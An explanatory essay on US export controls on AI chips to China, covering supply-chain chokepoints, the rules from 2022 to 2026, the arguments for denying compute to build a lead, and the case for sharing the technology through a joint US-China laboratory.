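# Withholding AI chips from a rival, or sharing the technology with it

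## How chips are withheld from a rival

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the processors that companies use to build and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It also restricts the sale of the machines that make those processors, and it has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to hold back some of theirs. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a background paper for American legislators, says the aims are to keep China away from advanced chips and the AI that runs on them, and to preserve an American lead in both. A lead in this debate usually means the number of months the rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. Keeping a technology from a rival is called denial. Its critics include chip sellers who want the Chinese market and people who would rather share AI with China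 than race against it.

### What a frontier chip does

A frontier chip is a processor from the newest generations used to train and run the most capable AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built for video games, and the American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and using it means multiplying grids of numbers. GPUs suit this work because they do many small multiplications at the same time (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Since 2017 Nvidia has added circuits that do only this work. Each of the first ones could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps.

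Training a model and running it make different demands on hardware. In training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and adjust its weights slightly after each batch, for weeks or months. Thousands of chips split the work and exchange results at every step, so the links between chips matter as well as the chips themselves. Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less arithmetic, but the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each word or so it produces, so memory speed is often the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory size and speed took well over three years to double.

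Compute means the total computing power available for training and running AI models. Governments care more about the national total than about any one chip, because chips can be combined. By the estimates that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite, the computing demand of large models doubles every six to ten months. The speed of a single chip takes about seventeen months to double, so developers have to buy more chips to make up the difference. Combining chips also limits the effect of a cap on chip quality. Four chips at a quarter of the speed perform as many operations as one fast chip, though they use more electricity and lose time passing data around. A country uses the same pool of compute for large training runs, the many smaller experiments that precede them, service to paying customers and military work.

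In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the export controls, opened a path for selling some chips to China but capped their number. One aim was to keep China's advanced computing capability from exceeding that of the United States.

### Where the supply chain narrows

Governments can withhold AI chips from a rival because very few firms can make them. A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain controlled by so few firms that governments can block a rival's access to it.

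The supply chain starts with design. Nvidia and its smaller competitor AMD, both in California, design the chips but do not manufacture them. They depend on specialised software, mainly from the American firms Cadence and Synopsys and an American-based unit of Germany's Siemens. Design is the weakest chokepoint because the Chinese company Huawei designs its own AI chips, the Ascend series, though it has difficulty getting them made.

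Very few firms can fabricate advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, using production processes it has partly tailored to Nvidia. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the only other firms near that level. China's best contract manufacturer, SMIC, is behind all three.

A finished processor then needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply nearly all of it. Changxin Memory Technologies leads the Chinese effort to catch up. Joining the memory and processor in one unit, called advanced packaging, is another specialised step, and TSMC again leads.

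Analysts disagree about how much leverage the United States has over China's chipmaking. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, says China must master memory, packaging and processor fabrication, and argues that the United States has little direct leverage over the first two. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts consider high-bandwidth memory a key chokepoint for Huawei's Ascend chips, and that China has reportedly pressed the United States to relax its controls on that memory. A government does not usually spend bargaining effort on restrictions that do it no harm, so the second view looks more accurate.

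Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds EUV machines. An older type uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and ASML and the Japanese firm Nikon make the best ones. A factory can still produce fairly advanced chips with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and causes more defects. The machines that deposit and etch the layers come mostly from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

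So the narrowest points of the chain are in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, and American law has to reach them there.

### How an export control reaches a foreign buyer

The United States withholds chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president authority over exports of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the reason it is controlled and the country it is going to.

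Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders a thousand Nvidia chips. Regulators first score the chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The exporter needs a licence if the chip scores above a set threshold. Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

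Whether a chip can be sold then depends on how the bureau reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless the applicant can show an unusual reason for approval, which some lawyers call an effective ban. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each sale. A change of policy alone can open or close a market for a chip.

The bureau also restricts sales according to who the buyer is. Its Entity List names companies and institutions that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them, even with some goods that others may buy freely. These restrictions apply only to the units named on the list. Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a government consortium in November 2020 and, according to the Congressional Research Service, reportedly moved research teams and technology to Honor. The bureau never listed Honor, which resumed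 dealing with American suppliers.

The chips in this example are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States, but two further rules can still bring them under American controls. The first covers foreign goods that contain more than a small share of American content. The second, the foreign direct product rule, covers goods that foreigners make with American technology, software or equipment, even if nothing inside them is American. In 2020 the bureau extended this rule to any firm anywhere that used such tools to produce chips for Huawei. Every advanced chip factory has American machines in it, so the rule applied to TSMC, which stopped taking Huawei's orders.

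Enforcement is weaker than the law's scope suggests. Liability for a forbidden end use generally depends on what the exporter knew, and American officials have had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China.

### Controls on chips and controls on machines

The first round of controls covered both the chips that train and run AI models and the equipment for making them, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Withholding chips reduces the compute a rival can add this year. Withholding equipment does little at first, since factories keep using the machines they have, but for many years it limits the chips the rival can make itself.

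Mistakenly allowing a sale also has longer-lasting effects when the product is a chipmaking machine rather than a chip. A chip loses much of its importance within a few years as faster ones replace it, but a lithography machine can print chips for a decade or more if its owner can get spare parts and repairs. Some lawmakers therefore want to restrict maintenance as well as sales.

Chipmaking machines are harder to control, though. Firms in allied countries build many of the critical ones, and their governments license exports under their own rules. Many tools work equally well for older and advanced production. A Chinese factory that is not on the Entity List can also buy equipment that a listed factory nearby cannot. The bureau alleged that some of the companies it listed in September 2025 had been passing controlled equipment to SMIC. McGuire (2025), a former National Security Council official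 testifying to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that only country-wide limits on all equipment capable of advanced production would be reliable, because lists of companies cannot keep up with China's factory construction and corporate structures.

A person can favour controls on chipmaking machines while opposing controls on the chips themselves. Anyone who hopes that selling chips will keep China dependent on American suppliers has good reason to keep withholding the machines, because the dependence ends once China can make equivalent chips at home.

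### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first broad rule appeared on October 7, 2022 and covered Nvidia's two leading data-centre chips, the A100 and H100. It was based partly on the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

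A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by limiting chips by both total performance and performance relative to size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less arithmetic power but fast HBM. It was poor for training but good for inference, and it stayed under the limits because they applied to arithmetic, not memory.

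The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), in effect from December 2, 2024, placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all of China and extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. It came with 140 additions to the Entity List.

The Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, in its last days in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three groups: eighteen close partners free of licensing, a large middle group with caps on total computing power, and adversaries including China, which faced a presumption that license applications would be denied. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed American models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce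 the rule.

Policy on direct sales to China went back and forth that year. The administration first required a licence for the H20, then in August approved sales on condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds. It also required licences for chip design software, but dropped that requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets, whose supply it controls. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the far more powerful H200 in return for a 25% payment. Defenders of the decision argue that sales keep Chinese developers on American hardware.

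The rule of January 15, 2026 put the H200 decision into effect. It moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Shipments of any one chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. The testing requirement also brings chips from Taiwan through American customs, where the government collects its 25% as a tariff. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the loosening would shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

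None of this stopped Chinese companies from renting chips they could not import. They could still use chips in another country through a cloud service, which is called remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's statement on its next rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said the rule was meant to prevent customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

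That rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains its terms. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s, whereas a leading laboratory's training cluster has tens of thousands of chips. Sites that pool their computing count as one. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies, and it formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the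 control on model weights.

Congress, meanwhile, has been trying to take some of these decisions away from the administration. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) described four bills in November:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track where their chips are.
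- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict the sale and maintenance of chipmaking equipment for China.
- The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department block Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in rented data centres abroad.

A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, failed in 2025 when Nvidia and the White House had it removed from the annual defence bill. This time the bills' supporters are in a stronger position because of a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. Megaspeed is under investigation for smuggling, which it denies.

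On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the new defence bill. It contains the first three measures, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that, by McGuire's reading, the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, include a softened MATCH Act that would still end sales of several critical tools, and instruct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. As of December 9, the House had not voted on the bill, and none of these measures was law.

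There are three broad positions on what the United States should do with these controls. The first is to tighten them on both chips and the machines that make them, to build a lead over China and use it well. The second is technology sharing, which means giving the rival models, methods or research results, usually in return for something, so that both sides have less reason to race. The third is to sell China chips, though generally not the very best, so that its AI developers keep depending on American suppliers and its own chipmakers have fewer customers.

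## The case for denying chips to build a lead

The strategy of building the largest possible lead dates from a speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, on September 16, 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the government had until then used a "sliding scale", which required the United States to stay only a couple of generations ahead. A rival could buy older technology, and then somewhat newer technology as American firms moved on. Sullivan dropped this approach for advanced logic and memory chips because so many other technologies depend on them. For these chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

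The October 2022 rule fits that aim, because a fixed limit on performance falls further behind the newest chips every year. The later decision to let China buy H200s looks more like the old sliding scale, since China still can't buy Nvidia's newer chips.

Sullivan also cited the war in Ukraine. The United States and its allies had cut Russia off from advanced technology earlier that year, and he said Russia now had to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls, if strict and lasting enough, could weaken an adversary's forces over time as well as stop technology from leaking.

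The fullest public defence of the strategy now comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Tarun Chhabra, who explained Sullivan's speech at a Brookings (2022) event as a Biden official, later became Anthropic's head of national security. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, urged a Senate subcommittee to keep "as large of a lead as possible", almost word for word what Sullivan had said. At the start of that year, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost. Anthropic's chief executive responded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025), arguing that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, develops the argument and describes two possible versions of 2028, one in which the United States is far ahead and one in which China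 is level or nearly so.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories whose chip supply it wants to cut, so it stands to gain from the policy. It has also given up some business by refusing to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), two think tanks that sell no models, make largely the same argument.

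### The argument in five steps

1. Compute drives capability. Developers get better models mainly by using more of it.
2. China lacks little else. It has the researchers, the data and the electricity.
3. The United States and its allies can close off the supply, because they control the chokepoints.
4. More compute also finds better algorithms, so China cannot easily invent its way around a shortage.
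5. AI that speeds up AI research compounds the gap. The side with better models improves them faster.

The first three steps are enough to give the United States a head start. The last two are supposed to make it last.

### Compute and its supply

The claim that compute drives capability rests on scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers use more computing to train them. In Amodei's invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Developers who want steady progress therefore need exponentially more compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025).

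McGuire also argued that China equals or surpasses the United States in every ingredient of AI other than chips, including data, research talent and electricity. According to Chhabra, China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, and has 80 to 100% more capacity than it needs, compared with about 15% more for American regional grids.

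Part of the compute gap might outlast the chip controls, because Chinese laboratories may also be short of money. Anthropic says that they lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute, and McGuire found that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. But the shortage of money is hard to separate from the shortage of chips, because a company that cannot buy good chips has less reason to build data centres.

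On supply, McGuire compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and under the plans it would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He then multiplied chip performance by the number of chips to compare the total computing power each company produces. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, Huawei's total came to 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A hundredfold increase in the number of chips Huawei makes would still leave it below half of Nvidia's output in 2027. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, adds that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, lags behind the H100, which Nvidia brought out in 2022.

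These figures cover what the two firms make, but Chinese companies also use chips that they bought, smuggled or rented. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, estimated that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, not counting smuggled ones. The American chips are also better on average. More than half of the Chinese total were weakened chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, so the size of the gap depends heavily on exports. McGuire calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029.

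Harithas also questioned whether national totals are the right measure, since China needs only one laboratory with enough chips to match the leading American laboratories. He thought China could assemble clusters of several hundred thousand chips, but that these would no longer be enough by around 2030, when a single model may require millions. Amodei expected models to require that many in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide ten or a hundred billion dollars' worth. Both accounts imply that the controls hurt China most once training runs become very large, and that many chips can get through before then.

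Supporters generally do not expect the controls to last forever. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* describes them as a way to prolong an American advantage during a critical period of AI development.

### Why a shortage is hard to invent around

A common objection is that scarcity makes engineers inventive. If Chinese laboratories learn to do more with fewer chips, the controls may make them more efficient competitors.

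Amodei's answer starts from what he calls compute multipliers, improvements that let a developer get the same result with less compute. A twofold multiplier halves the compute needed to train a given model. He says that leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2 times, sometimes find ones of about two, and very occasionally find one of about ten. They use the compute they save to train better models, so efficiency does not reduce their demand for chips. If two laboratories both adopt a twofold improvement, the one with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective compute.

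He thought DeepSeek's V3 model fitted this pattern. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged that V3 was about as good as the best American models would have been with half the compute. Together, these estimates imply that a model like V3 should cost about an eighth as much to train as an American model from a year earlier. DeepSeek's reported training cost was in line with that trend at best.

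Finding algorithmic improvements also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the House science committee that DeepSeek's headline training cost of about $5 million left out hundreds of earlier experiments that produced the insights behind the final run. This is why Anthropic calls such improvements "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it".

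The weak point in this argument is that a laboratory with more compute may find more improvements, but it keeps the advantage only as long as it keeps them secret. Amodei himself expected American laboratories to adopt DeepSeek's innovations soon, and Chinese laboratories read American research too. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories also rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability.

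### AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei's 2025 essay argued that if China could get millions of chips, both countries would have extremely capable AI, and China might then pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

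That was speculation in January 2025. Better evidence came in November 2026 with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They measured progress with an index that combines scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

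METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

If overall AI progress has doubled in speed, researchers' work must have sped up by much more, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Effective compute is the compute used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If only the algorithms sped up, they must have improved perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for effective compute to grow twice as fast. But researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model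 in which compute and labour matter equally, so doubling the speed of discovery with the same compute takes four times the labour. This gives a speed-up in labour of roughly four to nine times. She guesses that the figure today is about ten, because researchers find the easy improvements first and need more effort for each new one. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Under Cotra's model, a rival with as much research labour as the leader but an eleventh of the compute for experiments would find improvements at about 30% of the leader's speed (one divided by the square root of 11). AIs that do research also run on chips, so a shortage would reduce the rival's research labour too and slow it further. But a laboratory that is behind can copy the leader, and it has easier discoveries left to make.

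There are good reasons for caution about METR's estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. It applies to well-specified tasks, which are easier to test than the messier work of a company or an army. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The explanation is reasonable, but outsiders therefore cannot check much of the case for compounding, and Anthropic, which can, has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

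The larger gap in the evidence concerns China. METR studied one American company, so its finding supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research but does not show that the leader speeds up more than the rival. Anthropic itself says Chinese laboratories use American models as tools in their own research.

### How many months a compute advantage buys

A short formula turns a compute advantage into a lead. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows *g*-fold every year, and the rival always has 1/*k* as much. The rival then has today what the leader had *T* years ago. Over those *T* years the leader's effective compute grew by a factor of *g* to the power *T*, and this factor must equal *k*. Taking logarithms gives

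*T* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions, so *k* is 11. If *g* is 4, the lag is 2.40 / 1.39 = 1.73 years, or about 21 months. If *g* is 12, the lag is about 12 months. Anthropic's paper forecasts a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States closes the loopholes, up from "at least several months" now. With *k* at 11, a 12-month lead corresponds to 11-fold growth a year, and a 24-month lead to 3.3-fold growth.

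Current growth is probably faster. Training compute has been growing 4.2-fold a year, and Amodei guessed that efficiency gains added another factor of four. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 17-fold a year and a lag of ten months, though some hardware gains may be counted in both numbers. METR's results suggest that growth is now faster still. The last two rows of this table assume that its index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that both countries have sped up equally.

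| Yearly growth in effective compute | Basis | Lag when *k* = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Close to the growth of training compute alone | 21 months |
| 12-fold | Training compute plus roughly threefold efficiency gains | 12 months |
| 17-fold | Training compute plus Amodei's fourfold guess | 10 months |
| About 50-fold | The 17-fold rate, sped up 1.4 times | 7 months |
| About 210-fold | The 17-fold rate, sped up 1.9 times | 5 months |

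Faster progress shortens the lead in months but does not shrink the difference in capability. The leader still has 11 times the effective compute, but the rival needs fewer months to match any level the leader has reached.

The result changes if only the leader speeds up. If its progress becomes 1.9 times as fast while China continues at the 17-fold rate, the lag stays at ten months for the first ten months, because China is still passing through levels the leader reached before it accelerated. The lag then grows by almost six months a year, reaching about 17 months two years after the acceleration began. Whether a lead grows or shrinks during rapid progress therefore depends on how much of the acceleration reaches the rival.

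The formula assumes that effective compute alone determines capability and that growth is steady. The figure of 11 refers only to chips, so using it for effective compute assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms. If Chinese algorithms are worse, the true lag is longer. Distillation shortens the lag because the rival gains some capability without the compute needed to develop it independently.

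The figure also compares whole countries, so Harithas's point about concentration applies here too. Suppose China gave half its compute to one laboratory, while the largest American laboratory had a fifth of the American total. The American laboratory would then have 4.4 times as much compute as the Chinese one, and at 17-fold growth the lag would be about six months.

### What the lead is for

The most dramatic claims are military. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 essay, Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. His company, Anthropic, forecasts a shorter lead than that. Anthropic's paper makes a more modest case, using the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave to selected partners in April 2026. Mythos can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human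 help. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Even a lead of a few months matters here, because defenders can use the time to repair their software.

Supporters also want time to set rules. In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios, China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set norms for how governments and companies use AI. Anthropic adds that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models without careful testing, so a lead could give American developers time for safety work, if they choose to use it that way.

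The last use of a lead is bargaining. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks these talks will go best when the United States is far ahead. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines freely among its members and deny them to everyone else. Other countries could join once they met its standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. In this plan, denial is partly a way to make joining attractive.

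The kind of lead that is useful depends on its purpose. Armed forces benefit from a large gap in capability, which faster progress does not shrink. Safety testing, legislation and diplomacy depend on how long the lead lasts. Ten months is a long time for testing a model but a short time for negotiating a treaty, and the same compute advantage gives a shorter lead when progress speeds up.

Theft could also shrink a lead. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that China and several other countries could steal the first extremely capable models almost at once. One partial reply in the discussion is that the thieves would probably lack enough compute to run them at a competitive scale. If so, chip controls would still be useful after a theft, but the leader would have lost most of its lead in the models themselves.

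### Whether AI will spread fast enough for a lead to matter

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the whole strategy assumes the wrong timescale. Anthropic had written that a government could field a new military AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replied in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he examined more than ten general-purpose technologies, which change many parts of an economy, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armed forces, and it did so more through communications, transport and logistics than through weapons.

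The slow part of adopting AI is usually reorganising the work around it. Ding's example is an OpenAI team of three engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing the environment the AI worked in and checking its results. If three people at a leading AI company had to change their work that much, he argues, a whole army or economy will need a long time to reorganise.

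He also doubts Amodei's suggestion that China would make better use of equally good models. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite strong domestic suppliers. Ding also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military work.

Supporters of denial accept part of this. Chhabra warned the Senate that the United States could win the race to build models and still lose if its companies and government were slow to adopt them. Anthropic treats adoption as a separate front in the competition.

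The main answer to Ding is that AI may not behave like electricity. He concedes that it could differ if AI begins to improve itself, but a reader who admired his book commented under the article that he had not taken this possibility seriously enough. METR's findings, published five months later, strengthen the reader's point. AI companies are the first users of their own models, and they can use a new one for research without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. Some security work is similarly quick, as the Firefox case shows. Self-improvement could therefore be well under way inside the laboratories while most armies and businesses are still learning to use AI.

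But a laboratory's rapid progress does not by itself give a country more military or economic power. Drones need factories, and officers need to trust and understand the systems they command. If building the factories and training the officers takes ten years, a ten-month lead will have little effect on either unless it keeps growing. Ding argues that the drawbacks of denial also matter more over a period that long, because China would have time to build its own advanced chip industry and supply chains that future American controls could not reach.

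## The case for sharing the technology with a rival

Supporters of sharing often agree with supporters of denial about how powerful AI may become. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) that the United States and China should build the best models together. They start from the possibility that advanced AI will bring military dominance, and they conclude that neither country should try to get it first. Other writers would share less. Some would trade chips for limits on AI development, and others would share only methods for preventing accidents.

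### Why a close race favours a truce

A month earlier, Goldstein and Salib (2025) had responded in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* to the same Chinese model that led Amodei to call for tighter chip controls. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, has good reason to run, but two runners who start level should cancel the race if they can.

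A little algebra makes the condition exact. Let *W* be the value of winning, *L* the value of losing, *S* the value of a truce and *p* a country's chance of winning. Racing is better on average only if *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *S*, which means

*p* > (*S* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*).

Suppose dominance is worth 100, being dominated is worth 0, and a world where both countries have advanced AI is worth 80. A country should then race only if its chance of winning is above 80%. The two countries' chances cannot add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them would be better off with a truce. The 80 is invented, but Goldstein and Salib give a reason to set it high. Most of AI's potential benefits, such as faster growth, new science and cures for diseases, do not require dominating anyone.

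The same formula implies that the leading country will be harder to persuade. If the United States has eleven times China's compute, its leaders may well believe that their chance is above 80%. Successfully withholding chips therefore gives the leading country less reason to share the technology and its rival more reason to want a truce.

Goldstein and Salib also consider the objection that an AI race has no finish line and that each further step ahead may be worth more than the last. In their illustration, AI that is 5% better than the rival's might bring an extra 5% of world output, while AI that is 10% better might bring 20%. They reply that a step ahead is worth least when the two countries are nearly level, so extra spending gains each of them little, and the other can match it.

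That reply is weaker than the footrace argument. A country has to gain a small lead before it can gain a large one, so the small lead has value even if it brings little at first. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic makes this more important, since a slightly better model this year could help produce a much better one next year. The reply also assumes that the rival can match each investment, which chip controls are meant to prevent.

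### Why copying is cheap

If racing is dangerous, both sides could agree to stop, but Goldstein and Salib think this worked better for nuclear weapons than it would for AI. In the New START treaty, the United States and Russia agreed to halve their strategic missile launchers, and a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or hospitals. Giving up frontier AI, however, would also mean giving up the medicines, discoveries and income that the same models could produce, even if both sides kept their promises.

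Sharing avoids this drawback because a model is software. Economists call such goods non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A country that sends a rival a model's weights keeps its own copy, which it could not do with a missile. The leader can therefore let the rival catch up almost immediately and at almost no expense. If both countries always have the best model, neither gains a military advantage from it, and neither has to consider a preventive attack for fear of being weaker later.

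Although copying the technology is free, sharing it means the leader gives up its lead. A lead offers more than the "shot at ruling the world" that Goldstein and Salib say is all a country must give up for peace. It also gives the country time to repair software, for example. If Anthropic had sent Claude Mythos Preview to China on the day its selected partners received it, Chinese hackers could have started looking for weaknesses as soon as the Firefox developers did. Unless there were some arrangement to give defenders access first, sharing would leave both countries more exposed to attack each time a new model appeared.

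A government could promise to share every model, then secretly keep its best one and hand over an inferior version. Goldstein and Salib do not think a bare promise would be credible, so they propose a joint laboratory.

### How the joint laboratory would work

The two governments would begin by merging one of the best American laboratories with one of the best Chinese ones. Goldstein and Salib suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek, and call the result OpenSeek. It would combine the two companies' staff, knowledge and intellectual property, and recruit the best researchers in both countries by offering the highest pay and the most computing power. An American and a Chinese chief executive would run it together. The governments would have equal control and take equal shares of the profits in tax. Part of the purpose would be for researchers to exchange ideas, which competing companies try to stop them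 from doing at parties.

Both governments would put their AI investment into the laboratory and use regulation to support it, until it had the largest stock of compute in the world. The plan works only if the laboratory stays ahead of every other. As long as it does, a country gains little by secretly building a weaker model, and inspectors need to look only for projects large enough to overtake it. Goldstein and Salib expect such projects to be conspicuous because the best models need so much industrial capacity, but detecting them is still a hard problem.

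The laboratory would train one base model, the general system produced by the first and most expensive stage of training. It would then fine-tune that model, training it further on smaller sets of chosen examples, to make one version suited to American politics and values and another suited to China's. American researchers would therefore be helping to build a model that follows Chinese censorship rules, which Congress might find harder to accept than the merger itself.

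Goldstein and Salib's last requirement is the most demanding. They want the two countries to divide inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally. The number of copies of a model a country can run depends on how many chips it has. Suppose both countries have the same model, but the United States has eleven times as many chips. If China can run 100,000 copies, the United States can run 1.1 million, giving it eleven times as many AI programmers, intelligence analysts or hackers. Goldstein and Salib use the example of a 10,000-fold gap, which would make equal access to the model almost meaningless.

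Unequal compute could also make the two countries' models unequal again. If AIs do the research, a country with an eleventh of the other's chips has an eleventh of the labour and of the computing for experiments, so under Cotra's model it finds improvements at an eleventh of the speed. Giving it the best model once would not keep it level for long, because it would need every later improvement too.

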